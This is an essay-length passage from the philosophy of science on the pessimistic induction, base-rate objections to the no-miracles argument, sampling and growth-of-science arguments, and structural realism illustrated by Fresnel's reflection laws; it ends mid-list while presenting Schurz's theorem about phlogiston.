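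We can't calculate the false-positive rate from Laudan's list, because it leaves out the false theories that failed. If his twelve theories were the only successful ones among 24 false theories, half of all false theories succeeded and success was a poor test of truth. If there were 1,200 false theories, the false-positive rate was only 1%. Lewis therefore asked for historical evidence that a significant proportion of a random sample of false theories succeeded.

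### What this answer costs the realist

A realist who uses this answer has to say that true theories were once rare and are now common. Since she thinks success goes with truth, she also has to say the same of successful theories. In the example, about 6% of theories succeeded in the past and 50% succeed today.

Lewis accepts this commitment, but Saatsi finds it incredible. Saatsi suggests glancing through the *Journal of Mathematical Physics* and asking how many of its theories are successful by a realist's strict standards. Worrall thinks it fanciful that the share of false theories in a mature science could fall from 24 in 25 to less than half.

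It is also unclear which failed theories to count. Saatsi asks whether the pool should contain only the proposals of eminent scientists, everything that journals have published, or something else. If we add another 990 failed ideas to the past theories in the example, the false-positive rate drops from 5% to 2.5%, even though the successful theories are the same. A realist should not be able to make success a better sign of truth by counting more bad ideas.

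Lewis's answer also concedes a point to the anti-realist. In the example, about 50 false theories succeeded in the past because scientists tried nearly a thousand. Bas van Fraassen, a leading anti-realist, explains the success of science in general in a similar way. Theories compete and only those that predict well survive, so the survivors' success is unsurprising. A realist who accepts this explanation for the past needs a reason to reject it for the present. Lewis does not provide one, as Saatsi points out, and the example simply assumes that there are 500 true theories today.

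### Twenty theories in one field

Lange objects that the rejected theories may be concentrated in a few fields. Suppose science has ten fields. Nine have kept the same theory since they began, while the tenth has gone through twenty, including its present one. Scientists have then held 29 theories and rejected 19 of them, about two thirds. But we can't infer that most of today's ten theories will soon be rejected, because nine of the ten fields have never changed their theory. Lange calls this mistaken inference the turnover fallacy.

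Now suppose each of the ten fields has had three theories. Scientists have held 30 and rejected 20, which is again two thirds, but this time they have replaced the theory in every field twice. Pessimism about all ten fields would then be much more reasonable. We can't tell from the total number of rejected theories which of these histories is closer to the real one.

Lange concludes that the pessimist needs the premise that at most moments in the past, most of the theories scientists then accepted were false by today's standards. This may well be true if every field has changed theories twice, but it is false if all the changes happened in one field, because scientists would always have held nine of the ten theories they hold now. A list like Laudan's, which takes its examples from many centuries, does not establish this premise.

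Saatsi replies that Laudan was only denying that success is a reliable sign of truth, not predicting that theories would be replaced. This fully answers the charge of statistical error against the reductio version of the argument.

Saatsi also defends the statistical argument that each of today's theories is probably false. He argues that once success no longer counts as evidence of truth, we have no more reason to believe the nine stable theories than the rest, because the no-miracles argument appeals to their success, not how long they have lasted. A realist could argue that truth best explains lasting success, but in 2005 Saatsi knew of no developed argument of this kind.

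That defence is less convincing because it assumes, as Saatsi acknowledges, that all fields of science are alike in the ways that matter. Someone who knows that all 19 failures came from one field has good reason to doubt that assumption. Dellsén also supplies part of what Saatsi found missing, by arguing that a theory becomes safer the longer a competitive community fails to find a rival to it.

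### What "reliable" has to mean

According to Saatsi, Lewis's objection also fails against the reductio. The realist's central idea is that truth explains success. If that is right, it should hold at all times, however many failed theories there are. The number of failures would matter only if it were so large that chance could explain the successes.

This does not quite settle the matter, because the reductio concludes that success is not a "reliable" test, and "reliable" can mean two things. If it means that both error rates are low, Lewis is right. In the past row of the table, both rates are 5% even though most of the successful theories are false, so a list of successful false theories is consistent with the test being reliable.

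But low error rates are not enough to justify the realist's inference from a theory's success to its truth. That inference also requires most successful theories to be true. In the example, a past physicist who believed every successful theory would have been wrong about five times out of six. Today's realist needs a reason other than her theory's success to think she is better placed than this physicist, since the physicist's theories were successful too.

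Lewis has therefore shown that the historical cases do not prove that success is a bad test of truth. But if most successful theories of the past really were false, the cases still leave the realist without a justification for her confidence, which is close to what Laudan claimed.

Lewis's objection is stronger against the induction that concludes today's theories are probably false. That induction works only if true theories are no more common now than they used to be. A pessimist who omits this premise commits the fallacy. Adding it makes the reasoning correct, but the premise is hard to support. Neither Lewis nor Lange undermines the argument from a single counterexample, which does not depend on proportions.

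### The same gap in the no-miracles argument

Colin Howson had already raised a similar objection to the no-miracles argument in *Hume's Problem*. In terms of probability, the argument is that true theories very probably succeed and false ones very probably do not, so a successful theory is very probably true. This conclusion does not follow without the base rate, the share of true theories among all those considered. The next table again assumes that 95% of true theories and 5% of false ones succeed.

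| Base rate of true theories | Chance that a successful theory is true |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

In *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, Dyck (2023) notes that when psychologists ask the same question about a disease, the most common answer is 95%. That is correct only if half the population is ill. Physicians make this mistake too, so it would not be surprising if philosophers did.

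Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, combine the two objections to explain why the debate never seems to end. Anti-realists collect successful false theories to show that falsity often goes with success. Realists respond by tightening the definition of success, for instance by requiring new predictions, so that fewer false theories qualify. Neither side establishes the base rate, and without it neither can say how many successful theories are true.

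Doctors can find out how common a disease is, because infected people eventually develop symptoms and a more expensive test may be available. No such sign later identifies true theories, which in Magnus and Callender's words "merely continue to be true". A realist who had an independent way of finding out how many of our theories are true would therefore not need the no-miracles argument, while a realist who has none and simply assumes that many are true assumes what the anti-realist denies.

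She might try to avoid the problem by considering only the theories that mature sciences now accept. But scientists accepted those theories largely because they were successful, so nearly all of them will be successful whether or not they are true. Within this group, success therefore doesn't distinguish true theories from false ones.

The pessimist cannot determine the base rate any better than the realist can. She could not infer it from even a random sample of past theories, because the proportion of true theories may be different among present ones, and the two sides disagree about whether it is. Magnus and Callender compare this to pouring half the balls from one urn into another and then drawing only from the second. The draws are a guide to all the balls only if both halves contain the same mixture.

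### Can the realist ignore the base rate?

Stathis Psillos defended the no-miracles argument in 2009 by arguing that it is sometimes right to ignore base rates. He used a puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In a city where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a witness to an accident at night says that the taxi was blue. Tests show that she identifies colours correctly 80% of the time. The chance that the taxi was blue is about 41%, though most people say 80%. Out of 100 taxis, she would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and wrongly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so only 12 of the 29 she called blue would be blue.

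Psillos suggests that the witness may know that most taxis are green and so say "blue" only when she is sure. He thinks scientists who know that true theories are rare will be similarly cautious, so we should trust them when they call a theory true. Dyck answers that caution only lowers the false-positive rate. If one theory in a thousand is true and scientists still call 1% of false theories true, a theory they call true has about a 9% chance of being true.

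Psillos also argues that a base rate matters only if it helps to explain the outcome. People do take base rates into account when they learn that green taxis cause 85% of the accidents, because this suggests that their drivers are careless. He says that falsity does not explain success, so the large number of false theories is irrelevant. But how people reason doesn't prove how they should reason. Dyck applies Psillos's rule to medicine. Being healthy does not explain a positive test result either, so a doctor who followed the rule would diagnose a rare disease in everyone who tested positive, even when fewer than 2% of them had it.

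Psillos's last argument appeals to fairness. If there were many such accidents and the courts decided each case by the probabilities, the green company would lose every case, although it caused only 59% of the accidents. Psillos argues that rejecting every successful theory because most theories are false would be unfair in the same way. Dyck replies that trusting the witness every time would be just as unfair to the blue company, which caused only 41%. It is also hard to see who suffers an injustice when somebody misjudges a theory.

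A more promising defence, which Leah Henderson made in 2017, is that scientists do not pick theories at random. The relevant base rate is therefore the one among theories that scientists consider worth testing, which may be much higher than the rate among all conceivable theories. Worrall makes a similar point about doctors, who assume that a patient in their clinic is more likely to be ill than a passer-by, since people usually visit a clinic for a reason.

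Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2018 how the realist could estimate this rate indirectly. A successful theory is more likely to be true than false if theories in the pool succeed more than twice as often as false theories do. Suppose 12 out of 100 theories succeed, and 5% of false theories do. Even if all 100 were false, we would expect only 5 successes, so false theories can account for at most about 5 of the 12. In the example at the start of this section, today's theories easily meet the condition because 50% of them succeed, but the past theories fail it because only about 6% of them succeeded.

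This is progress, since historians have a better chance of estimating how often theories succeed than how often they are true. But Dyck points out that they would have to include every theory scientists tested, not only the famous ones. False theories that seem worth testing are also likely to succeed more often than false theories in general, and nobody knows how often. The anti-realist's case studies are meant to show that they succeed quite often, so the old disagreement returns as a disagreement about this rate.

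Dyck's example is the wave theory of light. The philosopher Cornelis Menke says the no-miracles argument works in this case because the theory succeeded repeatedly when no rival had any success. Laudan cites the same theory as one that was successful but false, because there is no ether. This disagreement is about what counts as approximately true, and better statistics would not resolve it.

Many realists say that the no-miracles argument rests on truth being the best explanation of success, not on probabilities. Magnus and Callender answer, much as Laudan did, that this will not persuade anti-realists. Dyck adds that a realist who insists that only truth can explain success can no longer use Lewis's answer to the pessimist, which is that a few of the many false theories of the past succeeded by luck.

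### One theory at a time

Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments, about all or most of science, with "retail" arguments about particular things such as atoms or neutrinos. When scientists debated whether atoms exist, they discussed specific experiments, and opponents such as the physicist Max Planck changed their minds. Nobody argued that most atomic theories turn out to be true.

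Base rates can matter in retail arguments too, but scientists can often find them in those cases. When physicists looked for the W particle, which the theory of the weak nuclear force had predicted, they had to estimate how often other processes produce events that look like those from a W particle. They could do this using separately tested theories of those processes. No comparable information exists about how often false theories in general look like true ones.

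Worrall objects that retail arguments are no-miracles arguments. Perrin's experiments convinced people because his results would have been an incredible coincidence if there were no atoms. Worrall thinks this reasoning was always about single theories with striking predictions, such as Fresnel's theory, which predicted the bright spot, and that the mistake was to describe scientists as if they drew theories from an urn. He admits that such reasoning is not a proof, since one can always construct another theory that makes the same successful prediction.

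Worrall is right that the arguments about atoms and about science as a whole use the same kind of reasoning. But how incredible a coincidence would be depends on what else could have produced the result, and scientists can investigate those alternatives for atoms in a way that nobody can for science as a whole.

Norton (2026), in *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, also thinks the no-miracles argument fails in general but can work in individual cases, such as Darwin's argument for natural selection. He applies a similar standard to the pessimist. It would be absurd to ask a modern astronomer to doubt that the Earth orbits the Sun because Ptolemy was wrong about the planets. Past failures are at most a reason to examine the present evidence carefully. Similarly, in the medical comparison, a doctor who has seen the germ under a microscope hardly needs to know how common the disease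 is.

Worrall restates the pessimist's argument without statistics, as a challenge about fundamental theories. He says that every fundamental theory a mature science now accepts contradicts at least one theory that scientists accepted earlier. General relativity contradicts Newton's account of space and time, and quantum mechanics contradicts classical mechanics. Less fundamental results have lasted much better. Scientists have accepted since the seventeenth century that light has a finite speed, though they have changed their minds several times about what light is.

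Like Hesse, Worrall thinks we should expect today's fundamental theories to be replaced too, unless someone can show that the evidence for them is better in kind and not just in degree. Magnus and Callender doubt that it is clear which theories are fundamental. Thermodynamics, for example, may once have counted as fundamental but no longer does. Still, the challenge avoids both statistical objections. It makes no claim about what share of successful theories are false, so Lewis's error rates do not affect it. Because it applies to each fundamental theory separately, a single field with an unusually turbulent history could not explain the whole pattern.

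## Is the historical record a fair guide to present theories?

Laudan put twelve theories on his list because each had succeeded and then failed. A list chosen this way can show that such theories exist, but not how common they are. It is also weak evidence about today's theories if they are far better supported than caloric or the ether ever was. Some realists have therefore sampled theories at random, and others have tried to show how much the evidence has grown.

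### Choosing and counting theories

In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi complains that Laudan's list of discarded theories is cherry-picked. A list made up only of failed theories cannot show how often theories fail. Mizrahi cites the philosopher Seungbae Park, who argued that any generalisation from the list commits the fallacy of biased statistics.

Some of the twelve, such as the four humours, also look weak by present standards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Lyons and Vickers have since compiled lists of thirteen and twenty cases, many with more impressive successes. But they also selected their cases deliberately, so their lists cannot be used to estimate a failure rate either.

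To estimate how often past theories failed, we have to decide what counts as one theory and when it has failed. Lyons lists Mendeleev's periodic law among the successful theories that were false, while the realist Ludwig Fahrbach lists the Periodic Table among the most secure results of science. Mendeleev arranged the elements by atomic weight. Chemists now use atomic number, which puts argon before potassium although argon is slightly heavier, but the repeating pattern has survived. Whether the theory failed or survived therefore depends on how much detail we count as part of it.

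### Forty entries from reference works

In 2013 Mizrahi drew random samples of 40 theories and 40 laws from reference works. Scientists regard clearly fewer than half of the items in each sample as false. K. Brad Wray called the work preliminary and thought it premature to settle the issue with samples of that size.

Mizrahi responded with a sample of posits. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of physics and chemistry and *The Oxford Companion to the History of Modern Science* for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and drew 40 of them with a random number generator.

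| Status today | Posits | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 32 | 80% | atom, enzyme, photon |
| Abandoned | 3 | 7.5% | ether, absolute space, epigenesis |
| Debated | 5 | 12.5% | superstrings, multiverse, jumping genes |

Two of these verdicts are doubtful. Biologists have long accepted jumping genes, whose discoverer, Barbara McClintock, won a Nobel Prize in 1983. Epigenesis, the view that an embryo forms its parts gradually instead of growing from a ready-made miniature, is closer to modern biology than the theory it competed with. Correcting both would raise the accepted share to 85%, which would help Mizrahi's argument.

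The sample is also large enough for his purpose. If the 1,046 entries represented the history of science fairly, 3 failures in 40 would make it very unlikely that scientists had abandoned more than about a fifth of their posits, whereas Laudan's guess of six to one implies that they abandoned 86%.

Mizrahi's other evidence is weaker. He searched life-science and physics journals for "posit" and related words, took 50 results from each search, and found 32 and 42 current posits. He compares these numbers with the 12 theories on Laudan's list. But the length of such a list depends on how long someone keeps looking, and the articles date from the 1980s or later, when scientists had little reason to mention phlogiston. He also reports that more than half of all physics articles in the JSTOR archive since 1995 contain the word "field", while "aether" has almost disappeared. But counting the word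 does not separate physical fields, such as the electromagnetic field, from fields of study, such as optics.

His timelines show that caloric and phlogiston each lasted less than a century, while oxygen and molecules have lasted more than two. He infers that posits that have lasted this long are unlikely to be abandoned. But astronomers abandoned crystalline spheres after believing in them for far longer than chemists have believed in oxygen.

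### Are reference works neutral?

The main doubt about the sample of 40 is that it comes from a dictionary of physics. Readers use the dictionary to look up terms that physicists use, so its editors have good reason to leave out most discarded ideas. Suppose scientists have abandoned 300 posits and still accept 100. If a dictionary covers all of the accepted posits and one in thirty of the abandoned ones, only 10 of its 110 entries, or 9%, concern abandoned posits. That is close to what Mizrahi found, even though scientists have abandoned three quarters of all posits in the example.

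Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries have entries on discarded theories, including caloric and phlogiston, and that the *Companion* covers science since the Renaissance. The editors therefore did not leave out every failure. But caloric and phlogiston are among the most famous failures, and a work that includes them may still omit hundreds of forgotten ones.

Counting posits instead of theories also raises the apparent survival rate, because scientists often keep a word while changing what they say about the thing. "Atom" is on Mizrahi's accepted list, but Dalton's atomic theory is on Lyons's list of false ones. Mizrahi considers the similar case of "planet", which meant a wandering star to Ptolemy's followers and a body orbiting the Sun to Copernicus. He replies that most realists now hold some version of the causal theory of reference, which allows a word to keep its reference through such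 changes. But anyone who applies this theory to "atom" should apply it to "caloric" too, and would then count hardly any failures.

A posit that scientists accept today may still fail. A chemist who sampled entries from a 1770 dictionary would have counted phlogiston as accepted. Mizrahi can answer that he is only testing the pessimist's premise, that scientists have abandoned most of their posits, and is not trying to prove realism. This is a fair answer, but the sample may then undermine that premise without giving the realist any reason to expect the 32 accepted posits to last.

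Mizrahi's sample does not refute every pessimistic argument either. Florian Müller objected in 2015 that Mizrahi had attacked only two premises of the reductio, and Mizrahi replied that one false premise makes an argument unsound. But the reductio needs only enough successful false theories, not a majority of failures, and the sample does not record which posits belonged to successful theories.

### Most of science is recent

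Fahrbach accepts that scientists have abandoned many successful theories, but thinks the timing matters. Fahrbach (2009), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, estimates that the number of journal articles published each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years for three centuries. The number of scientists has grown at about the same rate. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, recount that the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who pioneered such measurements, had found a shorter doubling time of 10 to 15 years. Price expected the growth to level off and discoveries to decline, which has not happened.

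Growth at this rate places most scientific work in the recent past. If the total doubles every *D* years, the share done in the last *T* years is

1 − (½)^(*T*/*D*)

If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, about 87% of all the work done up to 2009 dates from after 1950, and 96% from after 1915. Fahrbach uses the more cautious figures of at least 80% and 95%. By his reckoning, scientists abandoned all the theories on Laudan's list during the first 5% of scientific work. The changes in the theory of light, another common example, all came before the 1930s.

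Fahrbach proposes measuring the history of science by work done instead of by years. The overthrown theories are spread over several centuries on an ordinary timeline, and the stability of the last few decades looks like a short pause. When the timeline is scaled by work done, those theories fall close together near the beginning, followed by a long stable period.

He also calculates how often theories would change today if the rate per article had stayed the same. Between 1600 and 1915, scientists published about 3 million articles and changed their theory of light at least four times, which is more than one change per million articles. By his estimate they now publish more than 6 million articles a year, so at that rate there would be a revolution every other month. Even if his estimate were four times too high, there would be more than one a year.

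The calculation shows that revolutions have not increased in proportion to publications. Fahrbach takes this as a sign that the best theories have become secure. It could equally mean that the number of articles was never a good measure of how severely scientists test their basic theories, so his argument needs to show that more scientific work yields stronger evidence.

### Moderate and very high success

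Fahrbach's later papers try to supply this link. Fahrbach (2011), in *Theory Change and Degrees of Success*, treats success as a matter of degree, and the fullest version of the argument, which Fahrbach gives in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, has three grades:

- **Moderate:** the theory's correct predictions are of limited variety, and the predictions or the data are of limited precision.
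- **High:** the theory falls between the other two grades.
- **Very high:** the theory has made a very large and varied set of correct predictions, or some extremely precise ones, or both.

Theories can be graded by their success, but one that makes significant false predictions gets no grade. Scientists usually accept a theory when its success is still moderate. Fahrbach claims that practically all the theories they later rejected had only reached moderate success, whereas today's best theories have since risen to the highest grade. His examples include evolution, the Periodic Table, the germ theory of disease and the claim that there was an ice age 20,000 years ago. If theories stop failing once they rise above moderate success, the past gives us reason for optimism about those with the highest grade.

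He documents the growth of evidence. Palaeontologists knew 285 genera of dinosaurs in 1990 and 527 in 2005. Chemists had registered 75 million substances by 2013, and each new one could have turned out to contain something other than the known elements. In 2005 two teams confirmed Einstein's equation *E* = *mc*² to within 0.00004%, 55 times more accurately than the best earlier test.

For the theories on his list, this is a strong case. It is hard to imagine what could now persuade biologists that living things do not consist of cells. But Fahrbach leaves fundamental physics off the list, to be treated separately. He admits that some theories in that field are extremely successful but may not be even approximately true, because they seem to conflict with each other or have rivals that make the same predictions.

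This exception removes Newton's mechanics, the hardest case for Fahrbach. Newton's theory explained the tides and the motions of comets and planets, and it led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. Its predictions were varied and precise, so its success is hard to call merely moderate. Fahrbach's argument does not address Worrall's challenge that we should expect today's fundamental theories to be replaced, but it supports the other half of Worrall's view, that less fundamental results last.

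### More papers and harder tests

Effort is a poor measure of results in at least some fields. Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) discusses the finding that eighteen times as many people work on transistors as in 1971, but the density of transistors on a chip still grows by the same 35% a year. That percentage is now a much larger absolute gain, so how much productivity has declined depends on whether we measure percentage or absolute growth.

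Fahrbach agrees that more research need not produce better-tested theories, and describes four ways in which it can fail to do so:

1. Scientists may have no good theory that could benefit from the data, as in much of economics.
2. They may lack the computing power to work out what their theory predicts.
3. The data may be spread over many small theories, as in much of psychology.
4. Scientists seldom set out to test a theory again once they have accepted it.

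He thinks his best theories have escaped all four. Computers have largely removed the second obstacle, and a theory such as evolution avoids the third because evidence from fossils, anatomy and DNA all bears on it. He answers the fourth by saying that scientists test accepted theories while doing other work. For example, geologists use satellite positioning to measure how fast the Earth's plates move, but the measurements would also have revealed a serious error in plate tectonics.

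Most tests in passing are gentle, meaning that surviving one does little to confirm a theory. Fahrbach argues that the confirmation accumulates over many tests, and a simple calculation supports him. If a false theory has a 99% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing 1,000 independent tests is only about 1 in 23,000.

Passing many tests is good evidence for a theory only if the tests are independent and the theory could fail them if it were false. For two centuries, cannonballs and bridges tested Newton's mechanics, and it passed because relativity gives almost the same results at ordinary speeds. The discrepancy that mattered was a tiny one in Mercury's orbit, which more cannonballs would not have revealed. More tests of the same kind can therefore help rule out rivals that differ from our theory in the situations tested, but not rivals that differ only elsewhere.

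### Could a scientist in 1900 have said the same?

Wray's main objection to Fahrbach's argument is that earlier scientists could have reasoned in the same way. In *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science* (2018), Wray regards the argument as a tacit claim that the present is privileged.

The arithmetic supports his argument. When science grows exponentially at a steady rate, most scientific work is always recent. With a doubling time of 20 years, a physicist in 1900 could have said that 87% of all scientific work had been done after 1841, and that the evidence had never been so good. She might then have concluded that the ether theory was safe, though physicists later abandoned it.

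Fahrbach's first of two replies is that a past realist could not have pointed to a period in which all the best theories of every discipline had been stable, because Laudan's cases are spread fairly evenly over the centuries before 1900. This would be a real difference between her position and ours, but Fahrbach says only that no such period is evident, and has not searched for one systematically.

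Fahrbach also replies that the objection begs the question. A realist's reasoning in 1900 failed because scientists later overthrew some of her theories. To conclude that ours will fail too, we have to assume that the difference between her evidence and ours is too small to matter, which is what the two sides disagree about. Fahrbach asks us to imagine scientists in 2200 who have read the genome of every species and can measure time and mass to dozens of decimal places. Hardly anyone would think that the failure of caloric theory is much evidence against their theories. So there must be some amount of progress after which old failures no longer matter.

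This is right, but it does not show that we have already reached that point. If growth continues at the same rate, all scientific work up to now will be about 8% of the total by 2100. Fahrbach answers that the strength of our evidence does not depend on who looks back at it. But he admits that there is no agreed theory of confirmation that specifies how much success is enough, and that he relies on intuitive judgement. He adds that the burden of proof lies with the pessimist, who wants to extend past failures to the present. That is a fair defence against pessimism, but Fahrbach has the same burden when he argues for optimism, because he is also extending a past pattern.

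### Time to fail

Recent theories have also had less time to fail. Suppose the total number of theories ever proposed doubles every 20 years, and scientists abandon every theory exactly 100 years after proposing it. At any moment, only one theory in 32 will be more than 100 years old, so scientists will still accept 97% of all the theories ever proposed, even though they will eventually abandon every one. The same effect could produce a high share of accepted posits in Mizrahi's sample.

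This objection is weaker against Fahrbach's own examples because many are old. Biologists have accepted evolution since about 1870, and by his estimate 99% of biologists who ever lived have worked since then. But if overthrowing a theory takes decades however many scientists are working, having more biologists does not make up for a shorter period. *Innovation by Displacement* (2025) cites the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, and a 2019 study that linked the deaths of elite scientists to shifts in what their fields cite. The 50 to 80 years that Fahrbach examines cover only two or three scientific careers.

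Scientists did reject some theories in that period. Geologists stopped believing in fixed continents in the 1960s, and Vickers's list includes the steady-state theory of the universe, which most cosmologists rejected at about the same time. Fahrbach can reply that neither theory was more than moderately successful. That is plausible, but he says he judged the success of older rejected theories from general considerations, without examining any individually. If people rate theories' success after they know which ones failed, they can easily explain away every counterexample.

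### What a fair count would need

A better census would start from old textbooks instead of current dictionaries. Fahrbach himself suggests that critics search textbooks from the 1960s to 1980s for highly successful theories that scientists later abandoned. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield compared seven astronomy textbooks written over four decades and found that they largely agree on how the universe expanded and cooled from a hot, dense beginning.

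To turn such comparisons into a test, researchers would have to grade the evidence for each of a textbook's main claims as it stood at the time, if possible without knowing whether the claim survived. They could then count how many claims in each grade survived. The pessimistic argument requires a substantial number of failures in the top grade. Fahrbach's argument allows for one or two, but requires the failure rate to drop sharply as success increases.

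His own list of ten examples is much too short to establish this. Even if he had drawn the ten at random, their survival would not rule out a failure rate of one in four at the usual 95% confidence level. If he had drawn a hundred at random and all had survived, the highest failure rate not ruled out would fall to about 3%. But he chose his ten as examples of theories that have lasted, much as Laudan chose theories that had not.

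Researchers who measure turnover on a large scale usually rely on citations. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) uses two large sets of publication data to test, among other things, whether theories are harder to displace than methods. One of its measures is the D-index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the earlier works it built on. Citation measures let researchers compare many fields and periods without choosing cases by hand. But citations record which works scientists use, not which claims they believe. Chemists rarely cite Mendeleev when they use the periodic table, and scientists can stop citing a paper because everyone has accepted its claims.

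## Can realists keep the parts of old theories that survived?

Chemists gave up Mendeleev's ordering of the elements by atomic weight but kept the repeating pattern he had found. Many realists think that other successful past theories changed in the same way. On their view, a theory's success supports only the claims that produced that success, and later scientists have mostly kept those claims.

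The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed one version of this idea in 1993. He separated a theory's working posits, which scientists use to explain and predict, from its presuppositional posits, which merely have to exist for the explanations to be true. Stathis Psillos independently developed a similar strategy, now known as *divide et impera*, Latin for "divide and rule". For Psillos, a claim is essential to a prediction if the rest of the theory does not yield the prediction on its own and no other available claim could reasonably take the essential claim's place.

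The speed of sound is an example. Newton's method gives about 288 metres per second for air at 15 °C, but the measured speed is 340. Laplace explained that a sound wave compresses the air, which warms it, and the heat has no time to escape, so the air becomes springier. This raises the predicted speed by a factor of about 1.18, to 340. Laplace believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, but his calculation needs only the warming and the lack of time for heat to escape, both of which physicists still accept.

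### Reflected light and the ether

The most discussed case is the theory of reflected light that Augustin Fresnel published in 1823. When light falls on glass, the glass reflects some of it and lets the rest through. Fresnel worked out the proportions from these assumptions:

1. Light is a vibration of the ether at right angles to the ray. The ether is equally stiff in air and in glass but denser in glass, so light travels more slowly there.
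2. The part of the vibration that is parallel to the surface is the same just above the surface as just below it.
3. No energy is lost, and the energy of a vibration is proportional to the density of the ether and to the square of the amplitude.

Take a ray whose vibrations are parallel to the surface. Let its amplitude be 1, and let *R* and *T* be the amplitudes of the reflected and transmitted rays. The incoming ray makes an angle *i* with the perpendicular to the surface, and the transmitted ray an angle *r*. The second assumption gives

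1 + *R* = *T*

The third, together with equal stiffness and the known law of refraction, gives

(1 − *R*²) / tan *i* = *T*² / tan *r*

Dividing the second equation by the first leaves (1 − *R*) / tan *i* = (1 + *R*) / tan *r*, and solving for *R* gives Fresnel's formula:

*R* = −sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*)

For vibrations at right angles to these, the same method gives a formula with tangents in place of sines. At 45°, ordinary glass reflects about 9.2% of the energy of the first kind of light but 0.8% of the second. At about 56°, it reflects none of the second kind. Polarised sunglasses reduce glare by blocking the first kind.

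Physicists still use both formulas. They now derive them from Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, in which *R* and *T* describe an electric field. The parallel part of this field is the same on both sides of the surface, which gives Fresnel's first equation. The parallel part of the magnetic field is also the same on both sides, which gives (1 − *R*) / tan *i* = *T* / tan *r*. Multiplying these two equations together gives Fresnel's energy equation. The two derivations match almost line by line:

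| Fresnel | Physicists today |
|---|---|
| The ether vibrates across the ray | The electric field oscillates across the ray |
| The ether is denser in glass than in air | Glass responds more strongly than air to electric fields |
| The ether is equally stiff in both | Both respond almost equally to magnetic fields |
| The parallel part of the motion is the same on both sides | The parallel part of the electric field is the same on both sides |
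| Energy is conserved | Energy is conserved |

The algebra requires a quantity that behaves in these ways, but that quantity need not be the motion of a solid. If the ether were an unbroken solid, the part of its motion perpendicular to the surface would also have to match on both sides, or the ether would tear or overlap. Fresnel did not impose this condition. In his solution for the second kind of light, the perpendicular part changes at the surface by a factor of 2.25 for ordinary glass. An unbroken solid cannot move this way, but the electric field does change by this factor. Fresnel got the right formula by ignoring a consequence of his own picture of the ether, which is strong evidence that the formula's success did not depend on that picture.

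Later in the nineteenth century, the Irish mathematician James MacCullagh went further in this direction. According to *James MacCullagh's ether* (2010), he replaced mechanical models with a more abstract method, which led him to the structure that optics later shared with Maxwell's theory.

Philosophers disagree about how much this continuity proves. In a doctoral thesis, Saatsi (2005) concluded that more than mathematical structure survived the change from Fresnel to Maxwell, but not enough to say that the word "ether" referred to something real. Wright (2017), in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus*, objects that philosophers have badly distorted the history, since neither Maxwell nor his followers gave up the ether before Einstein's 1905 papers. Wright also points out that Fresnel's laws hold only in particular circumstances, so realists can't treat them as unconditional truths that passed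 from one theory to the next.

### Relations, or whatever survives

Henri Poincaré used Fresnel's equations in 1900 to answer the Parisian writers who had declared science bankrupt. He argued that the equations express relations between things, and that these relations remained just as real after Maxwell's theory replaced Fresnel's. Physicists had once called one of those things motion and now called it electric current, but Poincaré thought both names were only images of real objects that would always be hidden from us. Pierre Duhem similarly thought that a theory's mathematical classification of the phenomena tends to survive while its explanations do not. He took successful predictions of new phenomena as a sign that the classification reflected real relations.

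John Worrall revived Poincaré's view in 1989 under the name structural realism. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* explains, he wanted to accommodate both the no-miracles argument and the pessimistic induction. In his view, Fresnel's theory succeeded because its equations described real relations, but the pessimist is right that Fresnel was wrong about what light is.

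Ludwig Boltzmann took a wider view and was willing to keep whatever lasts, whether it is an equation or a kind of thing. Some physicists of his time regarded atoms as a temporary aid that scientists could discard once they had the right equations. Boltzmann replied that if the fate of old theories counts against atoms, it counts against equations too, unless the equations survive. He also argued that physicists had needed assumptions about atoms to construct the equations.

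In the case of light, a strict positivist accepts only the measured brightness of the reflected ray. Poincaré and Worrall also believe that something unobservable satisfies Fresnel's equations, but they make no claim about its nature. Someone who follows Boltzmann, as Kitcher and Psillos broadly do, can also believe that it carries energy and oscillates at right angles to the ray, because those claims contributed to the theory's success.

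In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman pointed out a technical problem for structural realism. A standard way to state only a theory's structure, due to Frank Ramsey, is to replace each theoretical term with "something". For example, "the ether vibrates" becomes "something has such and such relations to what we observe". Suppose a theory's only claim is that some relation puts four unobservable objects in a row. Any four objects can be listed in some order, so we learn only that there are at least four of them. In the same way, a purely structural version of a theory that fits all the observations is almost certain to be true, provided the world contains enough things. To say more, the structural realist has to specify which relations she means, and then she is no longer describing only structure.

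In *How Not to Be a Realist*, Votsis defends structural realism by challenging traditional realists to justify their claim to know more than structure. The challenge is fair, but Fresnel's case partly answers it. His derivation depended on the claim that light carries energy as much as it depended on any equation, and that claim is about light itself.

### A theorem about phlogiston

Laudan accepted that mechanics contains good examples of continuity but denied that they are typical. Gerhard Schurz, who also developed the prediction argument, replied in 2009 with a proof that a certain kind of continuity must occur whenever a new theory preserves enough of an old one's success. In *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, Schurz illustrates the theorem with phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought metals lose when they rust.

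Suppose chemists can test a metal by leaving it in moist air or by putting it in hydrochloric acid. In simplified form, the theorem needs four conditions:

1. The old and new theories can describe the tests and their results in shared words that belong to neither theory.
2. The old theory has a concept that shows itself in both tests. A metal rich in phlogiston rusts in moist air and dissolves in acid, while other metals do neither. A chemist who has seen a metal rust can therefore predict that it will dissolve.
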